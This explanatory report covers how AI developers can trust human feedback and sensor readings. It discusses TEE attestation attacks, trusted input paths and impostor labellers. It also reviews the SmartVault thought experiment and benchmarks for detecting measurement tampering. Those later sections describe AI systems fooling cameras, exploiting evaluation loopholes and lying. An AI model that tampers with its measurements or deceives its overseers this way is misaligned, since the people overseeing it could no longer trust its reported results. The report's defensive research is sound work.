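- The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had a trial implementation, whose code went into an archive in July.
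- Meta's Private Processing system, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, used one of the vulnerable bindings and later changed its specification to another one that also failed the analysis.

In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the relay attacks. Sardar cites this as a reason to include formal methods in such reviews.

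Some later advisories concerned simpler mistakes. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept reports from AMD machines even if the field that should tie the report to the connection was empty. The software skipped the check, so a sound protocol would not have prevented the problem.

Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 out of 10, while TEE.fail has no CVE number or score. This comparison is weak evidence because the chip makers treat TEE.fail as out of scope, which is a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

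### Did attestation fail, or only a protocol?

Van Lare, an engineering executive at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, accepts the findings but argues that they apply to only one way of building a protocol. The TEEs still isolate their contents and produce genuine reports, but the link between a report and a particular connection failed.

Sardar and colleagues want developers to "urgently" abandon attestation inside the handshake, though they don't claim to have broken the hardware. They also warn that successful attestation is not sufficient evidence that an AI agent remains under effective control, since it can't show whether the agent has the right permissions or whether people can still intervene.

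The two positions are therefore closer than the headlines suggested. A developer whose labels go to the wrong machine gains little from knowing that the hardware worked. But the distinction matters for deciding what to replace, because a software update can change a protocol but not a chip. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Van Lare recommends an approach that Anjuna sells and Sardar helped write a competing protocol proposal.

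The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard, has a working group on attestation called SEAT. SC Media reports that SEAT is incorporating formal verification into its work. An older proposal for intra-handshake attestation was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor changes the binding and adds a way to attest again after the handshake. In a September 2026 paper, Sardar and colleagues argue that the handshake part of the successor still allows relay attacks, because the binding includes no secret shared by the two ends. Their paper is an individual draft that does not represent IETF consensus, and neither it nor the successor proposal is a standard.

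### Attesting after the handshake

Once the handshake has finished, both computers can use its secrets to compute a value specific to that connection, called an exporter. The TEE includes the value in its report, and the client compares it with its own:

report data = H(exporter value || client's random number)

The approved software reports only the value from its own connection. If an impostor passes on a report from a genuine TEE, the report will contain the value for the impostor's connection to that TEE, so the client will see a mismatch. The client only needs to hold back its labels until the check succeeds. It can also repeat the check during a long session. Sardar and colleagues argue that most uses need repeated attestation anyway, so doing it inside the handshake as well adds complexity for little benefit.

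Van Lare prefers to attest each TEE before any application session exists, give a shared secret only to those that pass, and build the encrypted connection from that secret. He says an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest. This is true of a computer without a genuine TEE, but an attacker who controls a genuine TEE running the right software could obtain the secret unless whoever releases it also checks the machine's identity. The secret also has to reach the TEE safely, so the designer still has to tie an attestation report to a channel when the secret is delivered.

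Whichever method a developer chooses, labellers' computers should sign the labels before sending them. A machine that received the labels by mistake could then read or delay them, but could not alter them undetected.

### Tying a machine to a known data centre

None of these protocols reveals whether the TEE is in a guarded building. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding this information through a second root of trust, with the cloud company certifying the TPMs in its own servers. The client receives both a TEE report and a TPM quote, and accepts them only if their measurements match and the cloud company issued the TPM's certificate. Comparing the measurements is meant to catch an attacker who combines a report from one machine with a quote from another.

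This approach relies on the cloud company not to attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues consider that reasonable, because the company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack. They built a working version on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine only at launch and lacks the registers Intel provides for software loaded later.

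Sakurai objects that the scheme inherits the known weaknesses of TPMs, and that a TPM quote takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter to a label server that attests once per connection. The first objection is stronger, because TPM flaws get fixed slowly.

His own proposal, TEE Anchor, needs no TPM. Each major type of TEE has an identifier unique to the chip. An organisation reads the identifiers of its machines and signs a certificate for each one. The client checks the usual attestation report, then checks that the organisation has signed the chip identifier found in the report or in the chip maker's certificate. An attacker with an attestation key stolen from another machine would fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different chip.

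In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds for Intel's TEEs. Sakurai had to emulate Arm's version because no production hardware existed. Intel and AMD have their own schemes for showing who runs a machine, but each covers only that company's processors, and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

TEE Anchor shows which organisation manages a machine, but the client has to decide whether that organisation protects it. If a data supplier signed certificates for servers in its own office, the certificates would show the developer only that the supplier's staff could reach the hardware. A certificate from a large cloud company would give more assurance, since the supplier's staff can't walk into the cloud company's data centre. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines or who tampered with them before delivery. He suggests that organisations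 reset new machines to make any previously stolen keys useless. Organisations can also revoke certificates themselves if they discover a problem later.

Sakurai also suggests using TEE Anchor against the attacks on attested TLS. A guarded building makes it harder to physically steal a server's private key. But the right chip identifier doesn't by itself show that the connection ends at that chip, so a label server would need both a certificate of this kind and attestation tied to the connection.

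### Changing the silicon

The direct remedy for the memory-bus attacks is encryption that gives a different result each time the processor writes the same data to the same address:

stored value = E(key, address, counter, data)

The counter changes with every write, so four identical labels would produce four different stored values. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers varied its encryption this way and resisted this kind of attack. Intel discontinued it, partly because servers have far more memory and tracking a changing value for every block slows them down.

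In response to BadRAM, an earlier attack that altered memory modules, AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether several addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attestation report records that the check took place. However, the check can't rule out changes made after start-up, and it doesn't address deterministic encryption.

Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. Such a fix would come in new processors and would not protect existing servers. It would also not stop other physical attacks, such as interfering with a chip's voltage, which had already exposed the contents of AMD's firmware TPMs. A tamper-resistant server would need defences against those as well.

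### Changes after the check has passed

A model can change in memory after it passes a check. In October 2026 Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security tools, published a demonstration of this made with NVIDIA. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on the "integrity gap" between the model a computer loaded and the one "actually producing answers".

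Eclypsium's researchers altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it was running. 商傳媒's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (2026) reports that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such attacks took less than a minute and that users would not notice them. It used NVIDIA equipment but considered the problem common to other hardware, and two independent experts endorsed the findings.

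*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists components that control a running model, including firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. An attacker who compromised one of them might be able to bias the model. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block them.

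TEEs are one such protection, and a TEE that works as designed would stop a compromised hypervisor from changing a model's weights undetected. The demonstration is therefore a better reason to use TEEs than to avoid them. It does count against relying on a check of the model's file, or on an ordinary start-up record, without protecting the memory afterwards.

As with a chatbot, someone could alter a reward model's weights after loading, and its file would still have the right hash. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up. Repeating it would confirm that the machine was still a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) and would cover any software the TEE had measured since. It would not reveal a change to the weights in memory, because nothing measures them again after loading.

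## Can a system tell that a person gave the input?

A computer whose TPM quote passes every check will still accept keystrokes from any device that identifies itself as a keyboard. A USB device reports its own type when someone plugs it in, and the computer normally accepts the report. After that, keystrokes generated by a small circuit board look the same to the computer as keystrokes typed by a person.

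When a developer files a label under "human feedback", it is usually assuming three separate things:

- *Presence*: a human being gave the input.
- *Identity*: that human was the person authorised to give it.
- *Own judgement*: the choice was that person's own, and she did not, for example, copy it from an AI model.

A stranger at the labeller's keyboard would pass a check that a person is present, but not a check that the person is the labeller. A labeller who clicks on whichever answer a chatbot recommends would pass both checks, but the developer still wouldn't get the labeller's own judgment, which is what it paid for.

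### The trusted path

A trusted path is a link between a person and a program that other software on the machine can neither read nor imitate. One part of a trusted path is the secure attention key, a key combination that the operating system always handles itself, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows. A malicious program can copy the login screen, but it can't intercept those keys, so a person who presses them first will reach the real screen. This protects the person from other programs but not from a compromised operating system. It also doesn't prove that a person is present, because a device that emulates a keyboard can send the same keys.

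Researchers have tried to verify human input without relying on the operating system. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) aims to distinguish the emails and web requests that people send from those that malicious software sends from the same machine. It adds a small program, the attester, which runs beneath the operating system and monitors the keyboard and mouse. Before sending a message, an email program gives the attester a hash of it. The attester signs the hash only if someone has used the keyboard or mouse recently, typically within the last second. The receiving server can treat signed messages more favourably.

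The trusted computing base consists of about 30,000 lines of code (500 of them for the attester), the TPM, and the input devices with their drivers. Each signature took less than 10 milliseconds. The researchers tested the idea on a month of keyboard and mouse activity from 328 computers at Intel, combined with records of real spam. They estimated it would cut the spam getting past a filter by more than 92% without blocking any legitimate email.

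The estimate allowed for malicious software that waits until the user types and then gets its own message signed. The attester limits this to about one message a second, which removes most of the harm from spam because spammers depend on volume. This limit would protect human feedback much less. The attester detects recent clicks but not what the person chose, so when a labeller clicks on B, a compromised browser could use her click to get a signature on A.

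Gummadi and colleagues recognised that it would be better for the attester to take over the screen and ask the user directly, but they rejected this because people find such prompts annoying and soon click OK on all of them. They also considered comparing each message with the user's recent keystrokes, but that became too complicated when people switched between windows and edited their text. Their design would not detect a device posing as a keyboard, because they assumed that users would not attach custom input hardware.

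Zhou, Gligor and colleagues went further in *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (2012). Their hypervisor could give one small program exclusive use of particular devices, such as the keyboard and display, and shut out all other software, including the operating system. A simple handheld device, which held no secrets, let the user check that the hypervisor and program were the right ones. The user still had to trust the hypervisor, the keyboard, the display and the TPM. The handheld device also needed a way to identify the computer's TPM, or a relay attack could defeat the check.

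The main drawback of this approach is practical. *PROTECTION* (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) argues that hypervisors are hard to deploy and that formally verified ones offer few features. A hypervisor with enough features for ordinary users could be as large as an operating system, which would defeat the purpose of using one.

### Protecting the screen as well as the keys

Dhar and colleagues also explain why signing keystrokes is not enough, even if the signing device works perfectly. Suppose a user types 100 into a box, but a compromised computer displays 10. She assumes she missed a key and types another 0. The computer then submits 1000, and the signatures are valid because she did type every digit. The same trick would work on a labeller entering a score or a rubric weight.

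Their system, ProtectIOn, puts a small trusted box between the computer and the keyboard, mouse and monitor. It works in four steps:

1. The server signs a description of the form that the user should see, and the web page displays this as a QR code.
2. The box finds the code in the video signal, checks the signature and draws the form over it. The computer cannot see or change this part of the picture.
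3. While the user works on the form, the box dims the rest of the screen and passes none of her typing or clicks to the computer.
4. When she submits the form, the box signs her answers and sends them through the computer to the server, which rejects unsigned answers.

The box has to protect the mouse as well as the keyboard. An earlier system protected only typing, so the operating system could click "submit" while the user was halfway through a form.

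The prototype used about $140 of off-the-shelf parts. It delayed keystrokes by 0.17 milliseconds and the picture by about 22 milliseconds. It contained roughly 128,000 lines of code, compared with 25 million for the Chrome browser's open-source base. The dimming is meant to stop false instructions elsewhere on the screen from misleading the user. In an earlier study of browser attacks, dimming was effective 98% of the time, compared with 69% without protection. Dhar and colleagues assumed that their box would do about as well, but did not test the box on users.

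ProtectIOn removes the computer's operating system, browser and USB controller from the trusted computing base but leaves in the box, monitor, keyboard and mouse. The researchers explicitly exclude malicious USB devices from their threat model, so a keyboard with altered firmware could still turn a B into an A before the signal reached the box. The box itself sends its signed data to the computer by imitating a keyboard, which shows how little a computer can verify about the keyboard attached to it.

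The prototype would work better for approving actions than for comparing answers. A QR code holds at most about three kilobytes, enough to describe a payment or a command proposed by an AI agent. Two long answers would not fit in one code, and a labeller who reads them on the unprotected part of the screen may be comparing altered text.

### The touch test

The cheapest widely available tool is a security key, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The device holds a private key and signs a random number from the server only after somebody touches the device. Under WebAuthn, the web standard for security keys, the device's response records separately whether somebody touched it ("user presence") and whether it also checked a PIN or fingerprint ("user verification").

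A touch requirement stops malicious software from approving anything while nobody is at the desk. This would help against an AI agent that had gained control of the computer where people approve its actions. The agent couldn't press the button, though it could display a false prompt.

However, an ordinary security key has no screen, so it can't show the person touching it what she is approving. The computer controls what is sent to the key. If a compromised computer swapped a harmless request for a dangerous one, her touch would produce a valid signature on the dangerous one.

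### Confirming on a separate screen

A confirmation device is a security key with a small screen that shows the person what the key is about to sign. Some banks have given customers such devices to confirm payments.

Suppose a labeller has one on her desk. She reads a question with two answers on her computer and clicks on B. Then:

1. The server sends a random number through her computer to the device, and the labelling page sends the text "B preferred, item 4127".
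2. The device shows the text.
3. She reads it and presses a button on the device.
4. The device signs the text and the random number together.
5. The server checks the signature with the device's public key, checks that the number is the one it sent, and stores the label with its signature.

If something in her mouse or computer turned the B into an A before step 2, the device would show "A preferred, item 4127" and she could refuse. If something changed the label after step 4, the signature would no longer match. The developer therefore no longer has to trust her mouse and its firmware, the USB controller, the operating system, the browser or the network to accept that she confirmed B on item 4127. These components can still block the label, but they can't change it without giving her or the server a chance to detect the change. The signature also protects the label in the database, although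 an administrator could still delete it.

The developer still has to trust the confirmation device, including its screen, button and private key, and the server's record of which device belongs to whom. The developer also has to trust the large screen that shows the answers, because a labelling page that swapped the two answers would still get a valid signature on the wrong label. The device's small screen could show the opening words of the preferred answer, which would reveal a simple swap but not a change later in the answer. The labeller would have to read both answers on a trusted screen to prevent this problem entirely.

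The server should also include a hash of the question and both answers in what the device signs, and check it against its own copy. Otherwise someone with access to the database could later swap the texts stored under item 4127, and the signature would still be valid.

Dhar and colleagues criticise confirmation devices for being awkward to use, handling only simple text, and leading people to confirm without reading. The devices also take time to use. At five seconds per confirmation, a labeller who judges 1,000 pairs a day would spend about 83 minutes confirming them. She could confirm ten labels at once, but she would have to remember ten choices. For someone who approves a few risky actions a day, the time is trivial.

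### Phones as confirmation devices

A phone already has a screen and buttons, so a developer could use one instead of buying a separate device. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature, available since Android 9 on phones that support it, that runs its confirmation prompt in a trusted execution environment. The feature is meant to work even if someone has compromised the phone's operating system.

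An app first creates a key that can sign only text the user has confirmed in this way. According to Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*, a reference page for programmers, the phone then signs the displayed text together with a random number from the server. The server has to compare the text with what it expected, because the text is the only part the user has approved. In the labelling example, the server would have to check for "B preferred, item 4127" and ignore anything else the app sends about the choice.

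Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* lists what a manufacturer must guarantee. The operating system must not control any component that can drive the wire from the confirmation button. The prompt must ignore input for at least a second, so that a person already tapping the screen doesn't approve it by accident. If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the request instead of hiding the end of the message.

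These requirements proved burdensome. In an undated note to a code change, Android deprecated the interface through which manufacturers supply the feature, advising against further use and planning to retire it. Manufacturers could not share one implementation because each needed its own display code inside the trusted execution environment, and few app developers had adopted the feature. The note points to other mechanisms, such as keys that work only after the user unlocks them, which it describes as less secure but more widespread.

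A related change had also deprecated the methods that apps use. OmniROM's copy of a later change, *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid that to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". The programmers' reference page, last updated in February 2026, still documents the feature without a deprecation notice, but the reversal doesn't show that manufacturers have resumed work on it. A developer who wanted to use it would have to choose phones that support it and could not assume that later models would, so a dedicated device looks like a safer choice for approvals.

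### When somebody else is at the keys

The tools described so far mostly concern tampering without the user's knowledge. But the user may also deceive the developer, and employers have found that this happens on a large scale.

North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. The company sends a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home, but the address belongs to a helper in the United States who keeps many such laptops in a "laptop farm". In June 2025, the US Justice Department described how helpers had connected company laptops to keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switches, which let someone abroad see the screen and control the keyboard and mouse. KVM switches are ordinary office equipment that administrators use to operate servers remotely.

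In April 2026, a court sentenced two of the helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026). The article reports that the scheme used more than 80 stolen identities to get jobs at over 100 companies. The Justice Department says Kejia Wang supervised at least five others, who together hosted hundreds of company computers in their homes.

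Measured boot would not have exposed these workers, because each laptop was the one the company had sent and could have been running the approved software. The keystrokes arrived through a USB port, as they would from any keyboard. A touch test would have done little better, because the helper was near the laptop and could have touched the key on request. A fingerprint reader would also have accepted the helper if the helper had set it up with their own fingerprint.

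Checks at the time of hiring can fail too. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognise security threats, hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews, a background check and a comparison of his face with the photograph on his application. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reports that he had stolen an American's identity and used AI tools to alter a stock photograph. The company's security team caught him after detecting suspicious activity on the job.

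Amazon reported a different clue, a delay in keystrokes. A staffing agency had supplied the company with a systems administrator who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon sent a laptop there. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, citing Bloomberg's (2025) interview with Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, reports that keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of a few dozen. Amazon then watched the worker for several days and obtained the job application.

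The delay was a reason to investigate but would have been weak evidence by itself, because a slow home connection can also delay keystrokes. A laptop also first registers a keystroke when it reaches the USB port, so it isn't obvious how the measurement would include a delay before that point. Frank on Fraud's *A Tiny Lag in Her Keystrokes Gave Her Away* (2025) reports Schmidt's view that Amazon would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for such cases. Other employers may therefore have similar workers without knowing it.

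A company that buys labels from people working at home relies on the same kinds of evidence about who they are, though none of these cases involved anyone falsifying feedback for an AI system. If a labeller lends her account to a cousin, the labels may still be good. But when the labeller is a lawyer hired for her expertise, the developer ends up paying a lawyer's rate for the opinion of someone without legal training. An impostor who can approve an AI agent's actions is a much more serious problem.

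A confirmation device would help verify identity only if it reached the right person. If the developer posts it to the address on the application, it could end up in the same laptop farm. Handing it over in person after checking an identity document would be more reliable and is realistic for a few dozen people who approve risky actions.

### When the judgement comes from an AI model

A labeller who has not lied about her identity can also let an AI model do the work. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of the online workers they asked to summarise texts used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

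That figure comes from the early days of chatbots, and AI use has grown enormously since, so it is a poor guide to the rate in 2026. It also concerns writing, whereas a preference label may be a single click, with no prose for a detector to examine and nothing to paste. A labeller can show both answers to a chatbot on her phone and click the one it recommends, leaving no trace on her own computer.

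Software can also answer in the labeller's place. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions that researchers insert to catch careless or automated respondents. A developer therefore can't rely on such questions to tell whether a labeller is human, though the result doesn't show how many survey responses come from agents. A touch test would at least require a person to sit beside the agent and press a button for every answer.

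Developers do not always object to labelers using AI. A doctor may give a better label if she uses a chatbot to find a drug interaction she had forgotten, then decides for herself which answer is better. Her label loses its value as an independent check if she copies the chatbot's verdict, particularly when the chatbot resembles the system in training, because the two may make the same mistakes. The reward model would then learn those mistakes as human preferences.

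### Which tools support which claims

No tool in this table supports the claim that the judgement was the person's own. A confirmation screen comes closest because it shows that the person saw and accepted a particular choice, but they may have got that choice from a chatbot.

| Tool | Was a human present? | Was it the authorised human? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | No evidence | No evidence; it identifies only the computer |
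| Not-a-Bot | Yes, unless a device is imitating a keyboard | No evidence |
| ProtectIOn | Yes, if the keyboard and mouse are genuine | Only that the person had access to the box |
| Security key with touch | Yes | Only that the person had access to the key |
| Security key with PIN or fingerprint | Yes | Yes, if the right person set it up and has not shared the PIN |
| Confirmation device | Yes | As for a security key, with or without a PIN |
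| Identity check at hiring | Yes, on that day | Only on that day, and impostors have passed |
| Keystroke delay | No evidence | A long delay is a reason to investigate |

A developer who wants evidence that a particular person was present for an important approval could combine a confirmation device with a PIN and hand the device over in person. To learn whether labellers are thinking for themselves, the developer would have to study the labels or supervise the work.

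### The cost to workers' privacy

Software that measures keystroke delays has to record when a worker presses keys. These records can also show when she takes breaks and how fast she works, and her typing rhythm can help identify her. The software monitors honest workers as well as impostors, and a poor connection may make an honest worker look suspicious. Recording the screen is even more intrusive. Dhar and colleagues rejected signed screenshots partly because the images could reveal private information from other programs.

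Gummadi and colleagues tried to protect users' privacy. Their attester signs anonymously, so a server can verify that a signature came from one of several million genuine machines but can't identify which one. For web requests, the attester also leaves out the exact time since the user last typed or clicked. A developer can use these anonymous signatures to check that a person was present, but not who it was.

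A confirmation device requires less surveillance than monitoring software because it records only the choices a worker deliberately signs. If the device checks fingerprints, it can store them itself, so the employer never needs a copy. It does link every label to a named person, which the developer may want anyway to pay her. A data supplier could hold the list of names and give the developer only a public key for each labeller. The developer could then check signatures and discard one person's labels without knowing who she was, though it would have to trust the supplier to have checked her identity.

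## Can cameras and other sensors serve as trustworthy feedback?

A confirmation device protects a labeller's choice because she can compare the words on its small screen with what she meant to choose. Nobody can check a camera's picture this way, because there is no intended picture to compare it with. For example, if a robot earns a reward whenever a camera shows a cup on the shelf, a cardboard photograph of a cup could earn the reward even when the camera works perfectly and its picture reaches the server unaltered.

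A false reading can start in any of three places:

- *The scene.* The sensor correctly records something misleading. The simplest example is a camera pointed at a screen, which takes a genuine picture of an event that may never have happened.
- *The sensing element.* This is the part that turns light, sound or touch into an electrical signal. Security researchers have published ways of interfering with it in microphones, touchscreens and cameras. In one well-known case, voice assistants obeyed commands that nobody had spoken.
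- *The signal after the sensing element.* Software or wiring changes the reading, or substitutes another. In 2025 a Nikon camera signed a picture that its sensor had never taken.

As with labels, a signature doesn't protect against tampering that happens before signing, so a microphone's chip will sign a false signal from its sensing element as readily as a real one. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle offers more protection against false signals, because the same interference is less likely to affect both.

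### How a camera signs a picture

Several camera makers use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which records where an image came from and what has happened to it since. It works roughly like this:

1. The camera holds a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the manufacturer.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image, adds details such as the equipment used, and signs the result.
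3. If someone edits the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds a description of the changes and signs the new version.
4. Anyone who receives the file can check the signatures and certificates, and can look up whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, meaning declared it no longer valid.

Nikon describes the purpose as letting users prove that a photo was taken with one of its cameras.

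An AI developer could use such signatures more strictly than a newspaper can. Most pictures on the internet are unsigned, so a missing signature proves little, but a developer's server could reject every unsigned image from its own cameras. To reject yesterday's picture of the cup, the server would also have to send a fresh random number for the cameras to sign with each image.

### The Nikon Z6III

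Nikon added signed capture to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that his camera would sign a picture taken by another camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service that issued the certificates, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day.

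Horshack later got the camera to sign a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, which he had made with generative AI. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated one, not a photograph of a screen. The camera had put a valid signature on an image it had not captured, without anyone stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

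When Nikon suspended the service, it stopped issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because a signature no longer showed whether a picture was real or substituted.

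Even then, the false pictures still passed many checks. PetaPixel explains that the available checking tools could look up revoked certificates but did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, his pictures correctly failed. He asked the maintainers of one widely used tool to turn the lookup on by default. heise online's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites kept accepting the pictures, so Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

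Nikon had promised to announce when the service resumed. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), and Nikon appears to have made no such announcement since.

A developer that relies on signed images should therefore have its server look up revocations for every image, and set the image aside if the lookup fails. Revoking a certificate does not undo what a model has already learned from false pictures, so the developer also needs a log, like the one for keyboards, showing which camera supplied each image.

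### Signing closer to the sensor

In September 2026 Apple announced a mode for the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera's sensor signs the data as it captures them. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) describes how the phone then sends the signed data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which develop them into a picture that nobody can alter undetected. This should make a substitution like Horshack's harder, since a picture made elsewhere would lack the sensor's signature. But it also adds Apple's servers to the trusted computing base.

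Signing photos at the sensor also leaves the scene unprotected. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers quickly raised the possibility of photographing a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a display. The check would presumably reject a photograph of a cup but not a hollow plastic cup, which is three-dimensional. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers only still images, whereas a robot's cameras often produce video.

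A signature is evidence of an image's origin, and even a perfect one can't establish that the scene was what it appeared to be.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a thought experiment about this problem in which an AI system runs a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any given sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

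Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but leave the cameras showing a diamond. A person who sees only the footage would rate both kinds equally highly, so the search may select either.

To predict the false footage correctly, the system must in some sense contain the information that something would happen to the cameras. Developers need a way to get it to report that information. They could train it to answer questions about cases where they already know the truth, but it might learn either to report the information it has or to report what a person watching the footage would believe. Both would do well in training, because they give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases the developers have no correct answers to train on.

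The thought experiment applies however the system deceives the cameras, whether by placing a replica in front of them or by altering their signal. Signed capture would help against an altered signal but not against a replica.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns a narrower version of the problem into tests for language models. In these tests, several measurements all indicate success, and a detector has to determine whether the success is real.

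Each of the four datasets has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The detector learns from both parts but never sees the true answers for the untrusted one. This setup imitates the situation of a developer who understood what an AI system did while it copied human demonstrations, but can no longer follow its actions after reinforcement learning.

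In the simplest dataset, a short computer program represents the vault. A "robber" and a "protector" each change the program, and three measurements then give the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector's changes make the vault show a diamond's shine and name, so all three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

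The researchers first trained fairly small models to predict the measurements. They scored each model by how often it ranked a case where every measurement was positive above a case where at least one was not, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. They then used a similar score for the harder task of ranking real successes above fake ones.

| Question | Measurements | Score for predicting the measurements | Result for detecting fakes |
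|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and name of the contents | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the simple methods |
| Did the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | An auditor's findings from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 0.91 | Better than the simple methods, far from perfect |
| Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten version contains positive emotion, predictions or film references | 0.75 | Somewhat better than the simple methods |
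| Is a program correct? | Whether it passes its tests | 0.80 | No technique beat the simple methods |

The paper contradicts itself about the diamond. One passage says the four best techniques came close to a detector trained on the true answers, and another says none of them did.

The most successful technique overall used examples of failed tampering. If an AI system interferes with only one of two cameras, their footage will differ, and the developers will know that something is wrong. Roger and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of the model that predicts the measurements, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed, hoping it would recognise successful tampering by its resemblance to failed tampering.

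In the text and program datasets, inconsistent measurements often have innocent causes. For example, a program with an ordinary bug may pass four tests and fail the fifth. This may explain the weaker results on these datasets, though the researchers weren't sure. The limitation matters because they considered the program dataset the closest to a problem that developers would soon face. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has since warned that when models use loopholes to solve evaluation tasks, the evaluation may not measure what people think it does.

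The researchers wrote the false cases in these experiments themselves or had a model generate them, and none came from a system trying to escape detection. A system that loses reward whenever its sensors disagree has a reason to tamper with all of them or none, which would produce few of the inconsistent cases that the classifier needs. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering to fill this gap, which is easier than fooling every sensor at once.

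Later research points to a similar weakness with unfamiliar deception. In work published in 2026, Anthropic got open-weight models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. Their score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie that appeared in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These were lies in text, not false sensor readings, but an AI system that invented a new way to fool a camera would also present its detector with an unfamiliar kind of deception.

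*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a causal diagram to decide whether a strange reading comes from a measurement error, such as a faulty thermometer, or a real change in the system, such as an overheating boiler. The method performed well on synthetic and real data. But it starts from a reading that looks strange, and an AI system hiding a change would try to produce readings that look normal.

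Even a perfect detector would help only with outcomes that sensors can record soon after the AI system acts. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system running a power plant. It might hack the electricity meters, or buy and resell electricity instead of generating any. Enough good measurements would expose both, but measurements would be much less useful for judging research whose value nobody can recognise until years later.

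### Instruments inside somebody else's plant

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a related problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't be everywhere, so they leave cameras and other instruments in plants that the inspected party runs. They plan for an adversary who operates the plant and has the host state's support.

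The IAEA requires its own experts or an outside party to review an instrument's vulnerabilities before inspectors may use it for safeguards. Tamper-indicating enclosures protect the equipment between visits, but they have the same problems as other seals. The instruments also authenticate their data so that inspectors can detect changes made in transit.

The inspectors sometimes want readings from equipment that the operator already owns, such as the scale that weighs cylinders of uranium. One system, which engineers tested at the Springfields nuclear fuel site in England, splits the signal as close to the sensor as possible. The operator's computer receives its usual data, and the inspectors receive an authenticated copy. An operator who later alters the plant's records can't alter that copy, though he could still tamper with the scale or put the wrong thing on it.

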